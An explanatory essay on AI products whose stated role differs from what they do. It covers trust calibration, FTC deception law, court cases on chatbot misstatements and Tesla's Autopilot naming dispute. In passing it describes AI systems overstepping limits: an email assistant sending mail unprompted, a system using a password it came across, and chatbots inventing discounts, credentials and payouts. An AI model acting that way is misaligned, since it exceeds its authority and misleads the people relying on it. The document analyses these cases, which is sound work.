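# When an AI Product's Stated Role Differs from What It Does

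## What a product's role tells its users

Companies sell AI products under the names of human roles. Programs that write text are called assistants or copilots, and other products are sold as employees, doctors or lawyers. Most buyers cannot inspect the software, so they use the name and marketing to judge what the product can do and how closely they need to watch it. By the time a product turns out not to do what its name implies, somebody has usually relied on the name already. Regulators and courts have begun to decide who is responsible when this happens, mostly by applying law that is much older than the products.

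Suppose a company describes its email assistant as a tool for writing drafts. During setup, the user connects a mailbox and clicks through a permission screen that lets the assistant send mail as well as draft it. The product's *declared role* (what its name, marketing, interface and own statements present it as) is that of a drafting tool. Its *granted authority* (the actions it is technically able and permitted to take) includes sending mail in the user's name. Its *exercised authority* is what it actually does. It may only write drafts for months, then send a half-finished reply to a client without any change to its permissions.

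Someone who compared only the description with the assistant's record would have found nothing wrong until that evening. Comparing the description with the permissions would have turned up the problem on the first day. The three terms are a device for laying cases side by side and have no standing in law. They also leave room for a system that oversteps its grant, for instance by using a password it has come across. (Scales of autonomy, such as the five levels of Feng and co-authors, grade something narrower: how much of the work the user still directs.)

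A product can differ from its stated role in other ways besides its power to act. It may lack the *competence* that the role implies, as when a "research analyst" invents its figures. It may also lack the *credentials*. A system can be good at medicine and still hold no licence, so competence and credentials need separate checks. Its *aim* may differ if the maker has tuned an "adviser" to sell things or a "companion" to keep people talking. Finally, its *identity* may be unclear to third parties, who never chose the product and may take it for a human.

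A stated role can also overstate or understate what a product can do. The usual example of overstatement is Tesla's Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver despite its name. The email assistant's description understates what it can do by calling it a drafting tool, though it can also send email. Both errors can lead users to watch the system less closely than they should. If a description instead understates how well a product works, users are likely to check work that doesn't need checking or not use the product at all.

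### Trust that fits the system

An accurate role would help to produce what Lee and See (2004), in their research on automation, called *calibrated* trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) presents their model using the terms *overtrust*, for trust that exceeds the system's reliability, and *undertrust*, for trust that falls short of its abilities. Lee and See called the latter distrust. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They argue that to bring the two into line, users need a fairly accurate picture of what the system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. People without such a picture fall back on prior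 attitudes and superficial cues. A product's name is a very superficial cue, and it is often the first one users have.

Trust also differs from *reliance*, which means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. A user with a deadline may send a draft she doesn't trust, while another may trust the assistant and still write every email himself. Ryser and colleagues describe overtrust as excessive reliance, but their figures give some reason to separate the two. They cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots, without checking its accuracy. In their own survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, only six expressed unrestricted trust. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys asked different people different questions and free-text answers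 miss attitudes that respondents didn't think to write down. Still, it seems unwise to assume that users who say they are sceptical check the output.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, turn calibration into a number. Their prototype, a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks, keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1: $H$ for the user's trust and $M$ for the system's trustworthiness. The gap is

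$$\Delta = H - M.$$

The designer picks a threshold $\tau$. The user overtrusts the system if $\Delta$ is greater than $\tau$ and undertrusts it if $\Delta$ is less than $-\tau$. Anything in between counts as calibrated trust.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the evidence on the email assistant's work splits into 0.5 in favour of trusting it, 0.3 against and 0.2 undecided. $M$ is the midpoint between the favourable share alone (0.5) and the favourable and undecided shares combined (0.7), which is 0.6. Suppose also that the user's belief that the assistant is trustworthy is 0.75, with an uncertainty of 0.2. $H$ is the belief plus a fraction of the uncertainty, and a prior or "base rate" sets that fraction. With a base rate of 0.5, $H$ is 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85. The gap between $H$ and $M$ is 0.25, which counts as overtrust at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.3. Ding and colleagues recommend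 lower thresholds where the stakes are higher.

The arithmetic is simple, but neither $M$ nor $H$ can be observed directly. In the prototype, $M$ depended on an observer's judgement of how much each event should raise or lower trust, with no measurement of output quality. $H$ depended mostly on whether users accepted the chatbot's output (an effective weight of 0.845, against 0.155 for what they said about their trust), so it largely measures reliance. After 144 logged steps over fifteen sessions, Ding and colleagues also found that $M$ started from a general benchmark score, when evidence about the specific task would have been more relevant. A role name similarly encourages users to judge specific tasks by a general impression. An assistant might deserve a trust score of 0.9 for drafting and 0.3 for deciding when to send, but the name "assistant" gives the user a single impression of both.

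### When a role becomes a deceptive claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection regulator, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, even if it has not yet misled anyone. The Commission judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group the seller is targeting, such as children or the terminally ill. The representation, omission or practice must also be *material*, meaning likely to affect what people choose or how they use the product. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, and usually treats claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics the same way.

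The FTC judges an advertisement or transaction by the *net impression* of the whole, and it later made explicit that this includes an advertisement's format as well as its words (FTC, 2016). The 1983 letter leaves some room for the seller of an "AI lawyer" to argue that nobody takes the phrase literally. Sellers aren't liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and the Commission generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it refused to excuse a company that advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to other inflated claims. If reasonable people could read a phrase in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. So "lawyer" might be excused as a figure of speech for a product that finds court forms, but not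 for one whose advertisements promise to replace a law firm.

The email assistant would be a case of omission. In its letter, the FTC treats an omission as misleading when a seller leaves out information that people need to avoid forming a false belief from what the seller did tell them. "Writes your drafts", without mentioning sending, seems to fit, though the FTC also warns that leaving out a helpful fact is not always deceptive.

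A line in the terms of service often won't correct a misleading role name. The FTC reasons that reasonable consumers may read only the headline, and that other things the seller does may draw attention away from the qualification. Routine disclaimers may fail for the same reason. If the seller used deception to make first contact, the law may count that as a violation even when the buyer later learns the truth. A role name is a headline that users see each time they open the product, whereas many will click past the terms once and never return to them.

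In July 2026 the Commission proposed to apply this test to the answers that AI systems give. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until the end of that month. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), it would treat a company's undisclosed decision to steer a model away from the correct answer as deceptive, but not ordinary errors from technical limits. Disclosures would have to be more prominent the further a product departs from what users expect, and could not be buried in terms of service. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's powers and breaches the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. That is a serious objection to policing answers,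 but it has much less force against policing claims that a product holds a licence or can't send email, which the Commission can check without judging anyone's opinions.

### Who answers for what a chatbot promises

Consumer law deals with what sellers claim about a product. A different body of law, agency law, deals with what happens when one party acts for another (the *principal*). An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has in fact allowed. It has *apparent authority* to do what the principal's own conduct leads outsiders reasonably to believe it may do, and the principal can be bound by that too. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, applies the pair to a British shop whose chatbot invented an 80% discount. The shop had never allowed the chatbot to give discounts, so there was no actual authority; the commentary's question is what the shop had led its customers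 to believe. (The owner refunded the customer's deposit and cancelled the order.)

A chatbot may not legally be an agent, but McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) argues that the reasoning of agency law applies by analogy. It also argues that anything a company does to present a chatbot as an official channel makes the company more likely to be held to what the chatbot says. This doesn't depend on software permissions. A shop's chatbot with no access to the pricing system has no granted authority over prices, but customers may still have good reason to think it can quote them.

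Later commentary often cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but did not get the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason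 to check one part of the site against another. He decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless and misleading statement by someone who owes a duty of care, and a loss to a person who reasonably relied on it. He did not consider whether the chatbot had authority to bind the airline. Moffatt received 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

German courts have since reached similar results by other routes. Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, ran a chatbot that told website visitors its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither held that title, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). The judgment, in the text published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, records that the website's own pages never called the two men specialists, so the false claim came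 only from the chatbot. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. The law firm HÄRTING reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that it rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, a Munich court took the same view of Google's AI-written search summaries, holding that they are Google's own content and that Google is directly liable for false statements in them about companies.

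A Chinese court declined to enforce a chatbot's explicit promise. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot's reply offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 US dollars) if the information was wrong and, as Sixth Tone reports, suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, ruling that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot form a legal intention. It also found no demonstrable harm and no authorisation for the system to make binding promises, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

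These outcomes can be reconciled. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares. Liang was using a general-purpose product to ask about somebody else's university, and nothing in the reports suggests that the developer had presented it as a channel for settling claims. An apparent-authority analysis would distinguish the two cases on that basis, although Rivers didn't use one. But none of these courts enforced a chatbot's offer as a contract. Moffatt won damages for bad information, and the German cases concerned false statements of fact.

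Officials and commentators mostly want companies to bear the risk. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound when an employee signs in its name. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, told KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices in the state. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson criticized human-sounding language about AI agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he regards agents as tools and sees such language as an attempt to shield the companies behind them.

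A dispute in Toronto that same summer nearly tested the contract question. A BMW owner named Giacomelli was negotiating the sale of an X3 back to a dealership with "Quinn", who had offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that Giacomelli learned Quinn was a chatbot only when a sales representative phoned to withdraw the offer. The real offer was 20,000. The dealership restored the higher figure after CBC News got in touch, so no court had to rule on it. According to The Drive, the dealership's sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car as the amount the dealership was willing to pay.

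## Tesla's Autopilot and the effect of a name

Tesla began calling its driver-assistance software Autopilot in 2014 and added a product called Full Self-Driving in 2016. In the cars it sells to the public, both require the driver to watch the road at all times. There is more evidence about how people interpret these names than there is for almost any other role name. Researchers have asked drivers what "Autopilot" suggests, and have tested on a motorway how a confident introduction to a similar system changed people's driving. In December 2025 a California regulator ruled that both names were misleading.

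### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. (These differ from the five levels of autonomy for AI agents mentioned earlier.) At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its position in the lane. At Level 2, it controls both at once, so the driver may not need to steer or use the pedals for miles on a good road, but must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in limited conditions, and the person stands by to take over if the car signals. A Level 4 car also drives itself in limited conditions but doesn't need a person standing by, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

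The important distinction for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, explain that a person using a Level 2 system is always still driving, even with both hands off the wheel. This is hard to tell from the driver's seat because a Level 2 car behaves much like a Level 3 car on a clear road. The difference appears when the system meets something it can't handle. The 2018 version of Cadillac's Super Cruise, for example, could keep its lane and following distance on mapped, divided highways, but it could not change lanes or swerve around an obstacle, and it could hand control back to the driver with no advance notice. Drivers can't learn these limits from a smooth half hour on the road, so they have to learn them from what the company tells them.

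Tesla's Autopilot accelerates, brakes and keeps the car in its lane on highways, while Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals on city streets, according to Roy and Kirkham (2025), in *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*. Full Self-Driving does far more than Autopilot, but it is at the same level of automation because a human still has to supervise it in customers' cars.

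Tesla's website described its driver's aid as if it were a chauffeur. The *Accusation* (2022), which opened the California Department of Motor Vehicles' case, quotes the site as promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The same marketing told buyers that they could get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car look it up in their calendar. On arrival, they could get out at the entrance and the car would park itself.

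### What people infer from the word "Autopilot"

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, tested how drivers interpreted the name. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes the nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura both used. Interviewers gave only each system's name, without the make of car or a description of what the system did, and asked which behaviours would be safe while it was running.

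IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Respondents were also much more likely to think that a driver using Autopilot could safely look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on a cellphone. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and Teoh found less variation among the other four names.

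Each name drew about 800 answers, so a gap of fifteen points is much too wide to be chance. Even the nap figures come to roughly 48 people against 24. But about a third of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe under other names, some of them quite modest, so much of the misunderstanding existed regardless of the name.

On the hands-off question, respondents were most relaxed about letting go of the wheel with Autopilot, even though Tesla's manual described its steering as a hands-on feature. They were less relaxed about doing so with Super Cruise, which is designed for hands-off driving and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

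Teoh reports that only a limited proportion of the survey's respondents had ever used driver assistance. Owners have a manual, on-screen warnings and hours at the wheel to correct a first impression, so the survey can't show what Tesla owners believed after a year. It does show what the name suggests to someone thinking of buying or borrowing the car. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, pointed to owners who had plainly not absorbed the manual. IIHS lists three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019. In the latest, a preliminary federal investigation found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Such crashes are evidence that some owners relied on the system too much, but not of where they got the idea that they could.

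A second problem is that Autopilot was already famous. Even without the word "Tesla", respondents could have remembered years of news stories and videos about it, and few would have had similar associations with Driving Assistant Plus. The 48% may therefore reflect the product's reputation as well as its name. Separating the two effects would require testing names that respondents had never heard.

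### One car, two introductions

Singer and Jenness used invented names. In 2019 they recruited 90 licensed drivers around Washington, D.C., none of whom had ever driven a car with a Level 2 system, and put them in a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise and its logos covered. Half of the participants learned about the system under the name "DriveAssist" and half under the name "AutonoDrive". Participants in each group trained with a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. They then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway with the system on and a researcher beside them, and answered another questionnaire.

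The two versions differed in more than their names. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much effort it would save. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. In the DriveAssist guide, the driver kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. The AutonoDrive narrator was energetic until he got to the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. The researcher who gave the AutonoDrive demonstration raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and personally vouched for the system. Both versions contained all the important safety information, and neither contained anything false.

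Because the name and the training varied together, the results don't isolate the effect of the name. The experiment compares two complete ways of selling a product, which is fairly realistic, since Tesla's customers didn't encounter the name on its own either.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the two groups differed in what they thought the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight potential collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane or a car drifting in from the side, and asked whether the system would act to avoid them. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident on all eight, and on seven of eighteen questions about whether the car could control its speed and stay in its lane in various conditions. Chance alone would produce about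 one such result in eighteen questions, and the differences on the other eleven were in the same direction. Some of this confidence was mistaken, such as the belief that the car would slow down for a tollbooth. AutonoDrive participants were also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system.

The two groups then drove differently:

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
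| Time with hands away from the wheel, soon after switching on | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all sampled stretches | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to cars at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

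Drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel, so the first three rows measure confidence, not misuse. The figures for cars at the sides are more worrying. Every version of the training said outright that the system could not detect them, yet more than half of the AutonoDrive group still got this wrong after hearing it and driving the car. But the last row shows that many people could see that the name "AutonoDrive" oversold the system. Singer and Jenness don't report whether those people had more accurate beliefs.

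Near the far end of the route, the car reached the edge of its mapped area and gave control back without notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. The evidence that the two groups differed in how quickly they took over is weaker than some accounts suggest. Singer and Jenness counted more than four seconds as too slow, and on that measure the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .22, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five). They also note that 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took longer than five seconds, against 6% of DriveAssist drivers, or roughly eight people against two. The study's fact sheet, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), presents the five-second comparison as a finding and leaves out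 the non-significant four-second result. The researcher also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short.

The introduction may still have affected reactions, because the analysis left out drivers who already had a hand on the wheel when the alert came, and the DriveAssist group probably had more of them. Singer and Jenness also cite a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who gave people either trust-promoting or trust-lowering material about a Level 3 car. The group given trust-promoting material looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and was more likely to crash. But Level 3 allows drivers to look away, so the result doesn't apply directly to a car like Tesla's.

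#### Whether driving the car corrects the belief

Using the system didn't correct the false beliefs. Singer and Jenness expected the gap between the groups to shrink after the drive, and to some extent it did. The groups then differed on only three of the eight collision questions. But the gap shrank because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five questions, while the AutonoDrive group's answers hadn't changed significantly on any. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so. In half an hour on a quiet motorway, they had seen the car work but had seen very little of what it couldn't do.

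Longer experience may do more to correct drivers' beliefs. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or needlessly alarming descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Over three drives in six weeks, the participants' beliefs became more accurate. The people whose description had left out the problems started with high trust and ended with the lowest trust of the three groups, which suggests that overselling can also lose a company its customers' trust. Two years later, Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 drivers over ten trips on a real road and found that they tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training if they never encountered them. Drivers may therefore forget about a rare failure before it happens. They can't rely on the dashboard to fill the gap either. In a second study, IIHS showed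 80 volunteers video of a Mercedes display, and most of those without training struggled to identify when the lane-centering function had stopped steering.

### The California case

The DMV licenses the companies that make and sell cars in California, and it can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in 2021. Its accusation against Tesla's dealer licence is dated July 2022, but the DMV said in later press releases that it filed its accusations in November 2023, and didn't explain the difference.

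The California DMV accused Tesla of making untrue or misleading statements on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" represented that the cars would operate as autonomous vehicles, which they could not do either when the statements were made or at the time of filing. Tesla had published a disclaimer saying that the features needed active supervision and did not make the vehicle autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer did not cure the violation, because it contradicted the names and that contradiction was itself misleading. The agency asked for Tesla's licence to be suspended or revoked, and for restitution to anyone who had lost money.

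Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had no legal standing to act so many years later. It also said that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla's complaint about the delay has some merit as a matter of fairness, since a company that hears no objection for years may reasonably build a brand on a name. But the delay does not affect whether the name misleads someone buying a car today. Free speech is also a difficult defence for an advertiser, because US law gives misleading commercial claims little protection. In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case without a hearing, as TimesLIVE's *Tesla must face California’s false marketing claims concerning Autopilot* (2024) reports.

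An administrative law judge held the hearing on 21–25 July 2025. These judges hear disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate, then propose a decision that the agency can adopt or change. The judge considered the marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which quotes the decision at some length and is openly scornful of Tesla, shows that the judge treated the two names differently.

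Tesla had long said that "Autopilot" referred to aircraft autopilots, which do much of the flying while the pilot stays responsible. The judge accepted that the name was ambiguous rather than "unambiguously false", but held the ambiguity against Tesla, placing the name in a tradition of using unclear words to mislead people while keeping some deniability. A reasonable person could falsely believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention. The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception also counts ambiguity against the seller when a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false. The IIHS survey suggests that a great many people do read the name the way that concerned the judge.

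The judge was harsher on the name "Full Self-Driving", calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the phrase to mean that the car fully drove itself. It's awkward to defend the name as an obvious exaggeration when the product was sold for thousands of dollars beside a description of the car driving itself. Tesla also said that the line about "no action required" described what it intended for the future, but the judge pointed out that the line was in the present tense. Other copy had suggested that only legal obstacles stood between the cars and full autonomy, which would have encouraged readers to think the technology was ready.

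### The penalty and what Tesla changed

The judge's proposed decision of 20 November 2025 would have suspended Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. Tesla called the remedy draconian. The judge saw no reason to expect the misrepresentations to stop without the suspensions, but refused restitution because the case hadn't established any quantifiable financial harm.

On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings and softened the penalty. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the DMV permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so the Fremont factory could keep operating. The DMV would suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days unless the company addressed its use of the word "autopilot" within 60 days. Condon's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) and Petrow-Cohen's *Tesla pushes back against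 California's regulators* both give the deadline as 90 days. Sixty days from the decision ended on 14 February 2026.

Three days later, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep its licences. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) also mentions that Tesla had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla made that change during the case, and Roy and Kirkham report that the DMV narrowed its demands to "Autopilot" as a result.

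Tesla went further than the order required. In January it discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek suspects that the ruling gave Tesla a convenient occasion to push drivers towards the paid product. Strangely, Tesla dropped the Autopilot name, which the judge found ambiguous, but kept "Full Self-Driving", which the judge found plainly false, and added "(Supervised)" after it.

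In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, saying the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The case still appears to be undecided. Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never produced evidence that consumers in California were actually confused. It says that its marketing and manuals repeatedly state that the cars aren't autonomous, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

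The AAA Foundation experiment partly supports Tesla here. Its participants had read or heard the warnings, and nearly all of them knew that they had to keep watching the road. But they could still overestimate what the car would do if they looked away for a moment, and those who had heard its capabilities promoted overestimated it more. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* also says that a poll by Tesla's own expert in the DMV case found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. This claim appears in the article's opinion section, without the poll's questions or exact figures, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, Tesla would have to argue that a third of buyers is too few to make the names misleading.

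Car buyers who sued Tesla have had less success than the regulator. In a separate case over Full Self-Driving, a federal appeals court broke up the buyers' class action because they couldn't prove that every member had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to let the class claims go ahead. A claim based on a web page is harder to bring on behalf of all buyers than one based on a product's name, which every buyer sees.

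### Whether "Supervised" helps

The DMV treated the new name as a clarification, but in neither announcement did it mention testing whether drivers understand "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" better than the old name or supervise the car more closely. In 2022 the agency had argued that a disclaimer contradicting the label was itself misleading. The new name arguably contains the same contradiction, since a car that needs supervision isn't fully self-driving, though people are now more likely to see the qualification. Tesla also uses the Full Self-Driving brand with different levels of supervision. In December 2025 Roy and Kirkham reported that an unsupervised version was moving new cars around some of its factories, and that a robotaxi service in Austin ran on the software with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

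The earlier research offers indirect and mixed evidence. In the IIHS survey, Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" combined a word about piloting with a modest qualifier, and no more than 33% of respondents thought hands-off driving was safe under that name. This suggests that qualifiers may help, although Nissan's system was also less famous than Autopilot. The DriveAssist group used a system with a modest name and received careful training, but after a short drive its members still believed the car could do things it couldn't.

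The added word, "Supervised", describes the driver's duty, which 88 of 90 participants in the experiment already understood after their training. Their mistakes were about the car's abilities: whether it would notice a vehicle alongside or slow down for a bend. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after connecting 58 incidents to it. Electrek reports that the investigation covers cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. A driver told to supervise, but not told that the car may run a red light, has to work out alone what to watch for.

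## The same work labelled as an AI tool, an AI employee or a person

A name like Autopilot can mislead people about what a machine does. In an office, a role name may also change how people see their own part in the work. A manager who drafts a budget with a software tool probably thinks of the draft as hers. If the same draft comes from an "AI employee", she may think of it as someone else's work and of herself as the supervisor.

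Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether the label affects how well managers check the work. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and the other three researchers are at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the consulting firm BCG. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

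An "AI employee" in this sense is often the same software as an AI tool, but the company has given it a fixed role, with its own tasks, access to data or some power to act. The paper's example is an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and schedules routine payments. A manager must sign off before any money goes out, though this safeguard only works if the manager actually checks the payments.

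### Three stories about one set of documents

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from. In one, the manager had produced them with an AI tool. In another, they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisational chart. In the third, they came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

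Afterwards, the managers could ask for someone else to review the documents too. Nearly all of them did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. The managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

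The main measure of checking was an *F1 score*, which combines the share of planted errors a manager caught (recall, $R$) with the share of flagged passages that really were errors (precision, $P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If there are twenty errors to find and a manager flags ten passages, eight of them correctly, the manager has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of about 0.53. The formula penalises both missing errors and flagging everything.

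Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's drafts averaged an F1 score of 0.48, and the other two groups' averages were within 0.003 of that. Most of the managers worked at organisations that don't list AI agents on a chart, and telling them that ALEX-3 was a colleague barely affected how they worked.

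The effect appeared among managers whose organisations list agents. The table gives the change relative to the AI tool label in percentage points, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | "AI employee", all managers | "AI employee", organisations that list agents | Human employee, organisations that list agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0 | −7 | +5 |
| Share of errors caught | 0 | −7 | +5 |
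| Asked for further review, with stakes | +2 | +22 | −14 |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | −1 | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | +3 | +8 | no AI involved |

At the organisations that list agents, the F1 score fell from 44 under the tool label, a relative drop of 16%. Requests for further review rose from 50%, a relative increase of 44%.

### How far to believe the subgroup result

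Chance fairly often produces a null result overall and a large effect in one subgroup, especially when researchers can choose among many subgroups. The public fields of the trial's registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), list the outcomes in advance but don't mention a split by organisational chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about the latest version of the paper, Heil (2026) says the split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. However, the researchers asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels couldn't have influenced the answers.

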